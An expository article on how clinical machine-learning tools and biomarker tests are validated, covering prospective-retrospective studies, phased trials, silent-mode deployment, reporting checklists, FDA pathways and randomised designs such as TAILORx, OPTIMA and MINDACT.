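Both documents distinguish three properties that people often fail to separate when they call a test "validated". Analytic validity means that the test measures what it should and gives the same result when a laboratory repeats it. A mammogram model would meet this standard if it gave the same woman nearly the same score on machines from different manufacturers. Clinical validity means that the result reliably identifies or predicts the patient's condition, which researchers assess with the AUC and calibration. Clinical utility means that using the test benefits patients.

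A test can easily clear the second hurdle, clinical validity, and still fail the third. Suppose a score splits 20,000 women with early breast cancer into two equal groups, and the cancer returns within five years in 4% of one group and 6% of the other. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million, so the score has some clinical validity. But if doctors would recommend the same treatment at either risk, the score would not affect treatment. According to the Institute of Medicine committee, the FDA's reviews of such tests have concentrated on analytic and clinical validity, so FDA clearance does not imply that a test improves outcomes.

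Much of the evidence on machine learning in cancer also stops at clinical validity. Yadav and Gupta graded seven representative studies by maturity and placed six no higher than external or multicentre validation. They counted only the colonoscopy trial as a test of what happens when doctors use the software. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues note in *Discovery of predictive biomarkers for cancer therapy through computational approaches* that only a few computationally discovered predictors of treatment response have entered clinical use or are on their way there.

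### Testing a locked model on an old trial

Researchers usually show a test's clinical utility by running a new randomised trial. They have done this for gene tests, for example in the breast cancer trials TAILORx and MINDACT, but such trials are slow and expensive. The test may be obsolete by the time the trial ends, as *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies* points out. Many finished cancer trials have kept their patients' tumour samples, and in 2009 Simon, Paik and Hayes proposed running new tests on those samples and comparing the results with the outcomes already recorded. They called this a prospective-retrospective study because it applies a new plan to old samples.

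The design can give strong evidence because the patients have already been randomised. Surgeons took the samples before treatment, so the treatment cannot have affected the test result. If the test marks 300 patients as likely to benefit from a drug, about half of them will have received it, and apart from the drug, the two groups will differ only by chance. The comparison is therefore as fair as if researchers had tested each patient on joining the trial. Years of follow-up data are already available, and no new patient has to risk being treated on the basis of a faulty test.

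This reasoning holds only under certain conditions:

- The old trial compared the treatments that the test is supposed to help doctors choose between, in the kind of patients who would have the test.
- Enough samples survive, they represent the trial's patients, and the test works on stored material.
- The researchers have locked the test and written down their hypotheses and analysis plan before they run it.
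- At least two such studies, on different trials, give similar results.

The last condition guards against false positives. Because archives are valuable, many teams may try their tests on the same trial. If 20 teams each tried a useless test with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one would seem to work is about 64%. If each test also had to succeed in a second trial, that chance would fall to about 5%.

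Blinding also helps. *Prediction of benefit from docetaxel chemotherapy for HR-positive breast cancer* used leftover material from the French trial PACS-01. The laboratory team did not know any patient's treatment or outcome, and statisticians from the group that held the trial data wrote the analysis plan and did the analysis.

The 21-gene recurrence score, the best-known gene test in breast cancer, gained much of its credibility from tests on stored tumour samples from women who had taken the hormone drug tamoxifen in a large trial. Women with low scores had such a small risk of recurrence that chemotherapy could hardly have helped them. McShane and colleagues explain that, because of this evidence, the designers of the TAILORx trial decided to give low-scoring women hormone treatment without randomising them.

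### A model that reads prostate biopsies

Researchers have since applied the same design to a machine-learning model. Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer often also take hormone therapy, which suppresses testosterone and has unpleasant side effects. Many would do as well without it. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses digital images of biopsy slides and clinical data to try to identify the men who need hormone therapy. The model is known as ArteraAI, after the company that employs several of the paper's authors.

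The review *Catalyzing Precision Medicine* reports that the researchers drew on 5,727 patients from five randomised phase 3 trials. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a 2025 statement of the German Society of Radiation Oncology, reports that they kept one of the five, RTOG 9408, for validation. That trial had randomised men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy, and the researchers used data from 1,594 of them to validate the completed model.

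The model marked 543 of these men (34%) as likely to benefit. Among them, the rate at which cancer spread to distant parts of the body was about a third as high with hormone therapy as without it (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). The trial found no clear benefit in the other 1,051 men (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.43).

A significant effect in one group and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ, because the second result might only be imprecise. The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.34/0.92, or 0.37, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives it a confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.78. This excludes 1, so hormone therapy probably worked better in the men the model picked out.

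This makes the model predictive, meaning it forecasts how much a particular treatment will change a patient's outcome, whereas a prognostic model forecasts only how the patient will do. The German statement also describes a related model that researchers tested on 318 men from another trial, RTOG 9902. Its output was associated with more than twice the risk of distant spread (hazard ratio 2.33), after allowing for clinical factors. That result helps a doctor tell a patient what to expect but does not show which treatment he should have.

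The evidence for leaving out hormone therapy is weaker than the headline result suggests. The interval for the 1,051 men with a negative result extends down to 0.59, so hormone therapy could still reduce distant spread by 41% in this group. Men who are told they can skip the drug might reasonably want a more precise estimate. The validation also used only one trial, whereas McShane and colleagues generally want two.

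A 2026 review, *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, calls these models promising but not fully ready for deployment. Later work has extended them to the choice of long-term hormone therapy in high-risk cancer, again with data from several phase 3 trials. The review cautions that analyses of old trials may suffer from selection bias and may not reflect how much ordinary hospitals vary in preparing and scanning tissue, so a model that is accurate on slides from a trial archive could be less accurate on slides from a local laboratory.

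### Which lessons apply to tools that clinicians use?

The rules for building and checking gene-expression predictors apply almost unchanged to other medical models. Image models and risk scores can overfit, and their developers can choose a flattering cut-off or mix up labels as easily as the Duke group did. Locking a mammogram model should therefore include locking the software that adjusts the image before the model receives it. Locking a language model should include its hidden instructions and the settings that control randomness, since the same question can otherwise produce different advice on different days.

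Outside scrutiny is harder to apply to machine-learning tools. Baggerly and Coombes could find the errors because the cell-line data were public and the Duke group had posted its code. A company that trains a model on hospital records can seldom publish those records, and may not want to publish the model. The Institute of Medicine committee expected commercial developers either to submit their procedures to the FDA or to describe them in a publication. A regulator may be a good substitute for independent critics, but the outside reviewers at Duke saw only what the university chose to show them.

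Locking the model also does not fix how people use it. A gene test returns a number from a tumour sample, whoever orders it, but the effect of a chatbot or a risk score depends partly on its users, as it did with PRISM in Wales. To test such a tool as strictly as a gene test, researchers would have to specify how staff should use the output and then check how closely they did so.

The same difference limits the use of old trials. They suit models that help choose between treatments using material collected before treatment, such as a biopsy slide, a scan or a heart tracing. Researchers can't use them to learn how a radiologist would have responded to a warning she never received. They could have estimated PRISM's AUC from stored records, but not its effect on emergency admissions.

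Even for the prostate model, the archive shows only how well each treatment worked in each group of men, not whether doctors would trust a negative result enough to leave out hormone therapy or whether their patients would agree. The Institute of Medicine committee therefore describes a study of this kind as an indirect assessment of test-guided care.

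## How could the phases of a cancer drug trial be applied to a model?

Researchers eventually have to try a tool on live patients to see how staff respond to it. Cancer researchers test drugs on patients in phases, and whether those phases suit a model depends on the purpose of each phase.

In *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, Kimmelman and London (2015) argue that drug testing mainly produces information about how to use a drug. People often see it instead as a pipeline that delivers new drugs, in which every late failure is a waste. This information matters because a drug helps only at certain doses, at certain stages of a disease, in certain patients and alongside certain other treatments. Kimmelman and London call the drug together with all these conditions an intervention ensemble.

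Researchers need to learn the best setting for each condition in an ensemble, such as the dose that best balances benefit and harm. They also need to learn how far a doctor can move from that setting before the drug stops being useful. If a stroke drug works best three hours after the stroke, doctors still need to know whether to give it to someone who arrives later.

Researchers explore these settings in small, cheap trials in the early phases, then test the most promising combination in a large phase 3 trial. Some phase 3 trials will fail even after good work, because small trials without a comparison group often look promising by chance. But if a large trial starts too early and fails, researchers learn little, because it rules out only one of many ways to use the drug.

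The PRISM trial in Wales had this weakness because nobody had specified what practices should do with the risk scores. Smaller studies could first have compared routines, such as having a nurse telephone the patients at highest risk.

### The ensemble around a model

McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, apply the idea to machine learning. London is one of the co-authors. They list six things that researchers have to settle along with the model:

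- how the tool should benefit patients or the health system
- what task the model performs and how its output enters decisions
- how well it has to perform, compared with the alternatives
- how well it performs in different groups of patients
- the conditions in which it works, and where its performance gets worse
- how the hospital will monitor it

Their main example is IDx-DR, which examines images of the eye for damage from diabetes, so that primary care staff can refer patients to a specialist. A trial at ten primary care sites found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%, above the targets of 75% and 77.5% the researchers had set in advance. The camera operators had four hours of training, and the patients had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of eye damage.

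About 24% of the patients had the condition, and 73% of the positive results were correct. In a clinic where only 8% had it, 43% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. If the condition were rare enough, the referrals would no longer be worth the specialists' time, and an accuracy trial cannot show how rare that is. McCradden and colleagues also note that no study had directly tested whether patients reached a specialist sooner or had fewer eye problems.

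### Silent mode

Testing a model on stored records corresponds to laboratory work on a drug. Park and colleagues also include in this stage studies of how clinicians work and how well they do the task unaided, which give later phases a baseline.

The next step for a drug is to give it to a few people. A hospital can first run a model in silent mode, in which it makes predictions about live patients but nobody treating them sees the output. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) includes a chart comparing the development of drugs, surgical techniques and medical software, which places silent evaluation at a stage that exists only for software. Because the output is hidden from the people treating the patients, the first live test of a model can cover thousands of patients at little risk, whereas a phase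 1 drug trial has to stay small because doctors cannot hold back a drug's effect.

Silent mode can reveal that blood results reach the model hours later than the stored records suggested, or that the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. It also measures accuracy without the feedback that made the radiotherapy model look better as more patients died, because the predictions do not influence treatment.

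The test has to last long enough to include enough cases. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that silently runs an updated model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for seven days before using it. A week may be enough to find a broken data feed. But if 40 patients developed sepsis that week and the model caught 32, the estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

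### Is an alert threshold like a dose?

Park and colleagues compare finding a safe dose in phase 1 to setting the model's threshold, the cut-off at which it raises an alert. Lowering the threshold, like raising a dose, can increase both the benefits and the harms.

A model's threshold determines which patients it flags, so in that respect it is more like a trial's entry criteria than a dose, which determines how much of the drug each patient receives. Thresholds are also much easier to explore than doses, because researchers can calculate the sensitivity and specificity of every threshold from one set of silent predictions, but need new patients for every dose.

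Researchers cannot calculate how staff will react to the number of alerts while a model runs in silent mode, with its alerts hidden from staff. Suppose that at a high threshold the model raises 10 alerts a day, 4 of them for patients who are getting worse, and staff act on 80% of alerts. At a lower threshold it raises 40 alerts, 7 of them correct, but staff are so tired of them that they act on only 40%. If staff cannot tell the true alerts from the false ones, they help an average of 3.2 patients a day at the high threshold and 2.8 at the low one. Silent mode would show only that the lower threshold finds more patients.

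False alarms are the most obvious counterpart of toxicity. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis but raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Delay is another harm. Fosset and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images. In Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

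Misplaced trust is harder to see, because a doctor who accepts a wrong prediction may never learn it was wrong. Park and colleagues recommend simulated cases to check whether users trust the model too much or receive more information than they can handle. Researchers could include wrong outputs in some of these cases and count how often users accept them.

A drug's side effects mostly fall on the patients who take it, but a model can also harm a patient it does not flag, if a doctor takes the lack of an alert as reassurance. Frequent false alarms can also take nurses away from other patients on the ward. A small supervised trial that followed only flagged patients would miss both kinds of harm.

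### A small trial for signs of benefit

Phase 2 cancer trials commonly use a two-stage design that Richard Simon of the National Cancer Institute published in 1989 in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*. Its aim is to decide whether a drug deserves further testing while exposing as few patients as possible to a drug that doesn't work. The researchers choose one success rate that is too low to be interesting and another that would be worth pursuing. In a drug trial, success usually means that the tumour shrinks by at least half.

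The same method could test an alert meant to change care. Suppose a model warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, and a case counts as a success if independent reviewers judge that the doctor changed the treatment appropriately after the alert. The hospital considers a 20% success rate uninteresting, because doctors already change treatment in about that many similar cases without an alert. It considers 40% worthwhile.

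The researchers accept a 5% risk of passing an alert whose true rate is 20%, and a 20% risk of rejecting one whose true rate is 40%. Under the rule in Simon's tables for these rates and risks, they study 13 cases and stop if 3 or fewer succeed. Otherwise they continue to 43 cases in all, and take the alert further only if more than 12 succeed. The probabilities follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes when every case has the same chance of succeeding.

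| True success rate | Chance of stopping after 13 cases | Chance of passing | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 5% | 20.6 |
| 30% | 42% | 41% | 30.4 |
| 40% | 17% | 80% | 37.9 |

The design is attractive because it would reject three in four useless alerts after 13 cases, as the first row shows. An alert can pass with 13 successes in 43 cases, or 30%, so passing does not show that the true rate is 40%.

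The main danger, shown in the middle row, is that the trial has no control arm, so its conclusion depends on the hospital's guess that doctors would change treatment in 20% of cases without an alert. If the true figure is 30%, an alert that has no effect has a 41% chance of passing. This is less of a problem for drugs, because tumours seldom shrink by half without treatment, whereas doctors often change treatment without an alert. A small randomised comparison would avoid relying on this guess, but it would need about 130 cases to detect the same difference with the same error risks.

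The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. This is reasonable for 13 patients who take the same drug, but 13 alerts may all go to the same three doctors in their first week with the software. If one enthusiastic doctor handles half the cases, the result depends partly on that doctor. Simon warns that the patients in a very small first stage may be unrepresentative, and he gives an alternative design for the same success rates and error limits. It starts with 18 cases, stops if 4 or fewer succeed, and otherwise continues to 33, of which more than 10 must succeed. This design stops a useless alert early only half the time, but its first stage is larger and it never needs more than 33 cases.

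Because users get better with practice, Vasey and colleagues also draw on how new operations are tested, with researchers studying surgeons' learning curves before starting a large trial. Simon limited his designs to two stages because a tumour's response can take weeks or months to judge, and pausing recruitment more than once is disruptive. More frequent checks would be practical for software, because reviewers can often judge the response to an alert within a day or so.

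Some researchers already run small trials of this kind, though not necessarily with Simon's rules. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025) describes DEMONSTRATE, a study comparing care before and after clinicians start using a machine-learning tool that estimates patients' risks from opioids. The researchers want to learn whether the approach is feasible and get a rough estimate of its effect so they can plan a larger randomised trial.

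### Large trials, surveillance and shortcuts

Phase 3 becomes a randomised trial, preferably in several hospitals, that tests whether patients do better. Park and colleagues stress that the trial should compare clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who don't. Comparing clinicians against the model would not measure the effect of a tool meant to help them.

Phase 4 is surveillance. Fosset and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the model's performance and monitoring patients' outcomes, because one can change without the other. For example, a model may remain accurate after staff stop acting on its alerts. If deaths rise, only a comparison group can show whether the model is responsible.

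Several groups have turned this sequence into formal schemes, but the same phase number can mean very different things in different schemes. Tsopra, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), for example, wrote *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* for a European cancer consortium that predicts patients' response to treatment. The table shows the phase in which each scheme places each kind of study.

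| Kind of study | Park and colleagues | Tsopra and colleagues | Fosset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model and testing it on its own data | 0 | Preclinical | 1 |
| Testing it on new data | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Fitting the tool to its users and their workflow | 0 to 2 | – | 2 |
| Small live trial | 2 | – | 3 |
| Randomised trial | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Surveillance | 4 | – | 5 |

In the scheme of Tsopra and colleagues, a model can complete phases 1 and 2 using only stored data from other hospitals. No doctor will have used such a model before the large randomised trial, so that trial is the first test of how people respond to it. Kimmelman and London would expect a failure in that situation to teach little. A claim that a model has "passed phase 2" therefore means little without the name of the scheme.

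You et al. proposed four phases in 2025, which Fosset et al. summarise as safety, efficacy (whether the tool works under controlled conditions), effectiveness (whether it works in ordinary care) and monitoring. Fosset et al. object that this scheme does not specify which effect researchers have to estimate before a model moves to the next phase.

Their own version is a cycle. If monitoring shows that a model's calibration has drifted slightly and patients seem unaffected, the hospital keeps monitoring. If the drift could be harming patients, researchers run a trial that measures both the corrected model's performance and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in how doctors define the disease, the hospital pauses the tool until a new trial has tested its benefit. The cycle can also include schemes for approving changes in advance and for testing successive versions in one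 trial.

Fosset and colleagues would let a low-risk model go straight from feasibility testing to monitoring, without a pilot or a randomised trial, if it has performed well on outside data and its performance is stable. Novel or high-risk models should go through every phase.

The shortcut seems reasonable for a tool such as BoneXpert, which estimates the age of a patient's bones. Its main benefit is saving radiologists time, which researchers can measure directly. But it can be hard to tell in advance which tools are low-risk. PRISM only produced a list of patients, yet emergency admissions rose after practices received it.

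A stricter test is to ask what could happen if the output is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) is a review of software that helps surgeons recognise the anatomy around the gallbladder. It recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible surgical action. The model must pass tests on outside data, in silent mode and in small live studies before a comparative trial. Because serious bile duct injuries are rare, showing that the software prevents them will probably take a study in many hospitals with long follow-up.

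### What researchers should report at each phase

Even a trial that tests an ensemble properly may be of little use to other hospitals if its report leaves out half the ensemble. Expert groups have therefore written reporting checklists for different stages of testing. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published after consulting 151 experts, covers small live studies. Its 27 items focus on safety, signs of clinical benefit, how people work with the software, and preparation for a larger trial. It doesn't prescribe a study design, and it suits studies in which the researchers are still modifying the tool.

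SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI are guidelines for randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan written before the trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) lists the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the standard checklist for trial reports. Researchers should state which version of the model they used, whether it changed during the trial, how they handled poor or missing data, what skills users needed, and how the model's output was used in decisions.

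A report on a skin cancer tool that gives a percentage should state the figure at which doctors were supposed to remove the mole, and whether they did. Without that information, another hospital could install the same model and end up with a different intervention. Journal editors told Liu and colleagues that submitted trial reports often left out such details.

The checklists cover what researchers report about a trial, not how well they run it. Researchers can comply with CONSORT-AI without analysing the model's errors, as long as they explain why they didn't. CONSORT-AI also leaves out models that keep learning during use, because in 2020 its developers could find no concrete examples in healthcare.

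### What regulators require

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company usually needs large phase 3 trials to meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence". Most medical software instead reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the older product may itself have had little testing, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

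*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 96.2% went through 510(k). The De Novo route, for devices with no equivalent on the market, accounted for 2.5%, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, accounted for 1.3%.

Few of these devices have had a prospective study, which collects new data according to a plan instead of using old records. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial and classified 4 of those trials as retrospective. Only 3 devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

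This is probably an underestimate, because Abulibdeh and colleagues took the trial numbers from the FDA's summaries and so would miss unregistered studies and many trials that took place after clearance. They found trials for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, whereas *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025), which used the companies' submission documents, found prospective testing for 33 of 717. A review of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), found that 8% of the investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised trials, and that 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study.

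All of these figures are below a tenth. Some products, such as software that only speeds up a measurement, may not need a trial with patients' survival as its outcome. But a company with a riskier tool has little commercial reason to run such a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that investors reward start-ups for clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients benefit.

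Some people have wanted to move drugs in the same direction. Andrew von Eschenbach, a former head of the FDA, proposed approving drugs on safety alone and studying whether they work once they are on sale. Kimmelman and London reply that patients and health systems then face the questions researchers skipped before approval, and that it is harder to learn from the results during ordinary care.

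## Which trial design answers which question about a model?

A hospital or company running a randomised trial of a model has to choose whether to randomise the model's advice or the treatment that the advice concerns, and whether to enrol every patient or only some. These choices change the estimand (the exact effect the trial measures) and can change the number of patients needed a hundredfold.

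Cancer researchers have considered which trial designs to use for testing tumour markers. These are measurable features, such as a protein or a gene-expression score, that doctors use to forecast a patient's course or choose a treatment. A model's output can be used in the same way. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* describes three basic phase 3 designs, which it calls enrichment, stratified and strategy designs. Another design randomises only discordant cases, the patients for whom two ways of deciding give different answers.

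### Prognostic and predictive markers

A predictive marker forecasts how much a particular treatment will help patients, whereas a prognostic marker forecasts only how they will do. Researchers can easily mistake a prognostic marker for a predictive one when every patient in the data had the same treatment.

Suppose a model flags half the patients with a certain cancer, and all the patients take a new drug. Two years later, 60% of the flagged patients and 40% of the others are alive. The drug seems to work better in flagged patients, but the table shows two possible explanations for the difference.

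| Alive after two years | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 60% | 40% |
| Without the drug, if the model is only prognostic | 50% | 30% |
| Without the drug, if the model is predictive | 40% | 40% |

If the model is only prognostic, the drug adds 10 percentage points in both groups, and doctors should offer it to everyone. If the model is predictive, the drug adds 20 points in flagged patients and only causes side effects in the others. The top row is the same in both cases, so data on treated patients alone cannot show whether the model is predictive, however many patients there are.

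Records of untreated patients are a poor substitute for a control arm, because doctors may have withheld the drug from frail patients who would have done badly anyway. According to *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a review of immunotherapy for bladder cancer, calling a marker predictive therefore requires a randomised trial with a comparison treatment, marker measurements in both arms, and a test of interaction, which checks whether the treatment effect differs between marker groups by more than chance would explain.

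Machine-learning studies often don't test whether a model can help choose between treatments. Wang and colleagues describe PERCEPTION, a model that uses gene activity in single cells. It separated responders from non-responders with an AUC above 0.83 in data from myeloma patients taking a four-drug combination. That is good evidence that the model can predict response to this combination. But the same patients might have responded just as well to a different one, in which case the prediction wouldn't help doctors choose between the two.

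A marker that is only prognostic can still guide treatment. Suppose chemotherapy lowers every woman's risk of recurrence by a quarter. It prevents 12 recurrences per 200 women whose risk is 24%, but only 1 per 200 women whose risk is 2%. Many women in the second group would reasonably decline it. Much of the use of gene tests in breast cancer rests on this reasoning.

### Randomising the treatment in every marker group

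The most direct way to find out whether a marker is predictive is a marker-stratified trial. In outline:

> Everyone has the test → chance assigns treatment A or B within each marker group → researchers compare A with B in each group → they compare the two differences

To test a model this way, researchers would run it on every patient, hide the output from the doctors and randomise the treatment. The imaginary cancer centre needed a trial like this before it withheld radiotherapy from patients with poor forecasts. The trial would have shown a gain of 20 points from radiotherapy in those patients and no gain in patients with good forecasts. Spratt and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their prostate cancer model, using a completed trial.

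The estimand is the difference between two treatment effects, which takes many patients to measure. Suppose the model in the table above is predictive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point benefit in flagged patients, researchers would need to randomise about 190 of them. Showing that this benefit is larger than the benefit in the other group would take about 750 patients, half of them flagged, because the uncertainty in both estimates goes into the comparison.

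A marker-stratified trial does not show whether doctors would act on the model's output, because they never see it. It is also unethical when doctors already know which treatment is better for one of the groups.

The TAILORx trial avoided the ethical problem by randomising only where doctors were unsure. Sparano, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer*, report its results for 9,719 women whose cancer was sensitive to hormones and had not spread to the lymph nodes. All were to have hormone therapy, and the trial examined which of them also needed chemotherapy. The 21-gene recurrence score, which runs from 0 to 100, determined how the researchers assigned chemotherapy.

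| Score | Women | Assigned treatment | No distant recurrence after nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1,619 | Hormone therapy | 96.8% |
| 11 to 25 | 3,399 | Hormone therapy, by chance | 94.5% |
| 11 to 25 | 3,312 | Hormone therapy and chemotherapy, by chance | 95.0% |
| 26 or more | 1,389 | Hormone therapy and chemotherapy | 86.8% |

The main endpoint was recurrence, a second cancer or death. Women in the middle range who skipped chemotherapy had a hazard ratio of 1.08 for these events (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.24). The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio of 1.32 would be unacceptable. At that ratio, about 87% of women would be free of these events after five years instead of 90%. The interval ended below 1.32, and overall survival after nine years was almost identical in the two arms (93.9% and 93.8%).

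Younger women may be an exception. Among women aged 50 or under, chemotherapy lowered the rate of distant recurrence by nine years by 6.5 percentage points for those with scores of 21 to 25, and by 1.6 points for those with scores of 16 to 20. These analyses were exploratory, and overall survival was similar. Sparano and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may have helped partly by bringing on early menopause, which lowers oestrogen. Only 13% of the premenopausal women had treatment to suppress their ovaries, so the trial could not show whether it would have worked as well as chemotherapy.

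TAILORx also could not show how much chemotherapy helped women with scores of 26 or more, because the researchers assigned it to all of them. They did worse than the other women despite the chemotherapy, which makes the score prognostic. The evidence that these high-scoring women benefit from chemotherapy comes from stored samples from earlier trials. Within the randomised range, Sparano and colleagues found no significant interaction between the score and the effect of chemotherapy. So the trial gives good grounds for leaving out chemotherapy at most scores up to 25, but its randomised data do not establish that the score is predictive.

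### Randomising only the patients the test flags

When researchers have strong reasons to think a treatment works only in marker-positive patients, they can leave the others out. This is an enrichment trial:

> Everyone has the test → only flagged patients join → chance assigns the new treatment or the usual one → researchers compare the two arms

According to *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine*, the developers of trastuzumab, an antibody against the HER2 protein, used this enrichment design, randomising only patients with metastatic breast cancer whose tumours had tested positive for HER2. The design is most efficient when fewer than half of patients are marker-positive and the treatment does little for the rest. If a quarter are positive and the drug does nothing for the others, a trial that enrolled everyone would need to randomise about 16 times as many patients as an enrichment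 trial. The enrichment trial would have to screen four patients for each one it randomised, but the number screened would be only about a quarter of the number randomised in the larger trial.

*Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* warns that an enrichment trial can lose much of its power if the cut-off for marker positivity is not well established, and that finding enough marker-positive patients may take longer.

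A general practice could use this design with the emergency-admission score from the earlier example. It would score all 1,000 patients, then randomly choose which of the 100 in the high group the nurse telephones. This would estimate the effect of the call on patients the model flags. The design would be a good way to compare routines before a larger trial.

The trial would not show whether the model had picked the right people. The calls might help the 200 patients in the middle group more, if many in the high group are too ill for a phone call to keep them out of hospital, but the trial left the middle group out. The same gap exists for drugs. *Evidence for Treatment-by-Biomarker interaction for FDA-approved Oncology Drugs* points out that approving a drug only for marker-positive patients, on the basis of trials in those patients, "does not indicate that the biomarker is a good one".

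### Randomising the use of the test

A strategy trial compares care guided by the test with care that does without it:

> Chance assigns test-guided care or usual care → doctors treat the patients → researchers compare everyone in one arm with everyone in the other

A trial that compares strategies estimates the effect of introducing the test for everybody eligible, which is close to what a hospital wants to know before it buys a model. PRISM and the Swedish mammography trial MASAI both used this design.

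OPTIMA, a breast cancer trial that reported its first results in 2026, is a recent example from cancer research. It enrolled 4,429 people aged 40 or over for whom doctors would normally recommend chemotherapy, most of them with cancer in the lymph nodes. In the control arm, everyone was to have chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy. In the other arm, treatment depended on the patient's score on the 50-gene Prosigna test. Patients who scored above 60 had both treatments, and the rest had hormone therapy alone. According to Medical Brief's *DNA test helps breast cancer patients avoid chemo* (2026), which reproduces the researchers' abstract, patients who had chemotherapy did not know which arm they were in.

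The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026) reports that, after a median follow-up of four years, the estimated share of patients alive and free of breast cancer at five years was 91.8% in the control arm and 90.3% in the test-guided arm (hazard ratio 1.03). This met the criterion for non-inferiority, with a margin of three percentage points that the researchers had set after consulting patients and clinicians, according to the University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy*. Four years is short for a cancer that can return much later, although Robert Stein, who presented the results, said most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears in the first five years.

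The result is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for the test, but it does not show that the test identified which patients needed chemotherapy. If chemotherapy did nothing for any of these patients, choosing at random who could skip it would also have been non-inferior. OPTIMA's main comparison cannot rule this out, because patients with high scores were to have chemotherapy in both arms.

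A strategy trial of a model has the same weakness. If patients do better when a nurse telephones the people on the model's list, the benefit may come from the calls themselves, and calling randomly chosen patients might help as much. Researchers could check by adding a third arm in which the nurse telephones patients picked at random. The scoping review *Study designs for clinical trials applied to personalised medicine* includes a related variant that randomly assigns treatment within the control arm, which lets researchers see whether the treatment works when no test guides its use.

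The OPTIMA researchers reduced another weakness by also testing tumours from the control arm, which let them directly compare patients with low scores, about 68% of the total. These patients' five-year rates were 94.8% with chemotherapy and 93.6% without, a difference of 1.2 points. Since only they were meant to have different treatment in the two arms, the difference across the whole trial should have been about 0.68 × 1.2, or 0.8 points, but it was 1.5. The other 0.7 points are probably chance variation among patients whose treatment was the same, which shows how such patients can add noise to a result.

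The low-score comparison is also relevant to the question about younger women that TAILORx left open. Premenopausal patients in OPTIMA had their ovaries suppressed unless chemotherapy had already stopped them working. Among those with low scores, the five-year rates were 95.5% with chemotherapy and 94.2% without. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.60 to 1.80, so it does not exclude a substantial benefit from chemotherapy.

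### Randomising only the disagreements

If most patients would have the same treatment either way, researchers can leave them out of the randomisation:

> Everyone has both assessments → if they agree, doctors treat accordingly → if they disagree, chance decides which one to follow → researchers compare outcomes among the discordant patients

*Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* explains that only patients for whom the two assessments disagree can be expected to differ in treatment and therefore in outcome. The estimand is the difference in outcome between following one assessment and following the other in those patients. Multiplying it by their share of all patients gives the effect on the whole population, provided that the choice of assessment does not affect the other patients.

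MINDACT, a European trial of a 70-gene test in 6,693 patients with early breast cancer, used this design. Doctors estimated each woman's clinical risk from features such as the tumour's size and grade, and the test classified her genomic risk. Women at low risk on both measures did not have chemotherapy, and those at high risk on both did. When the two measures disagreed, the trial randomly assigned women to treatment based on either their clinical or their genomic risk. This assignment decided whether the roughly 1,500 women with high clinical but low genomic risk had chemotherapy.

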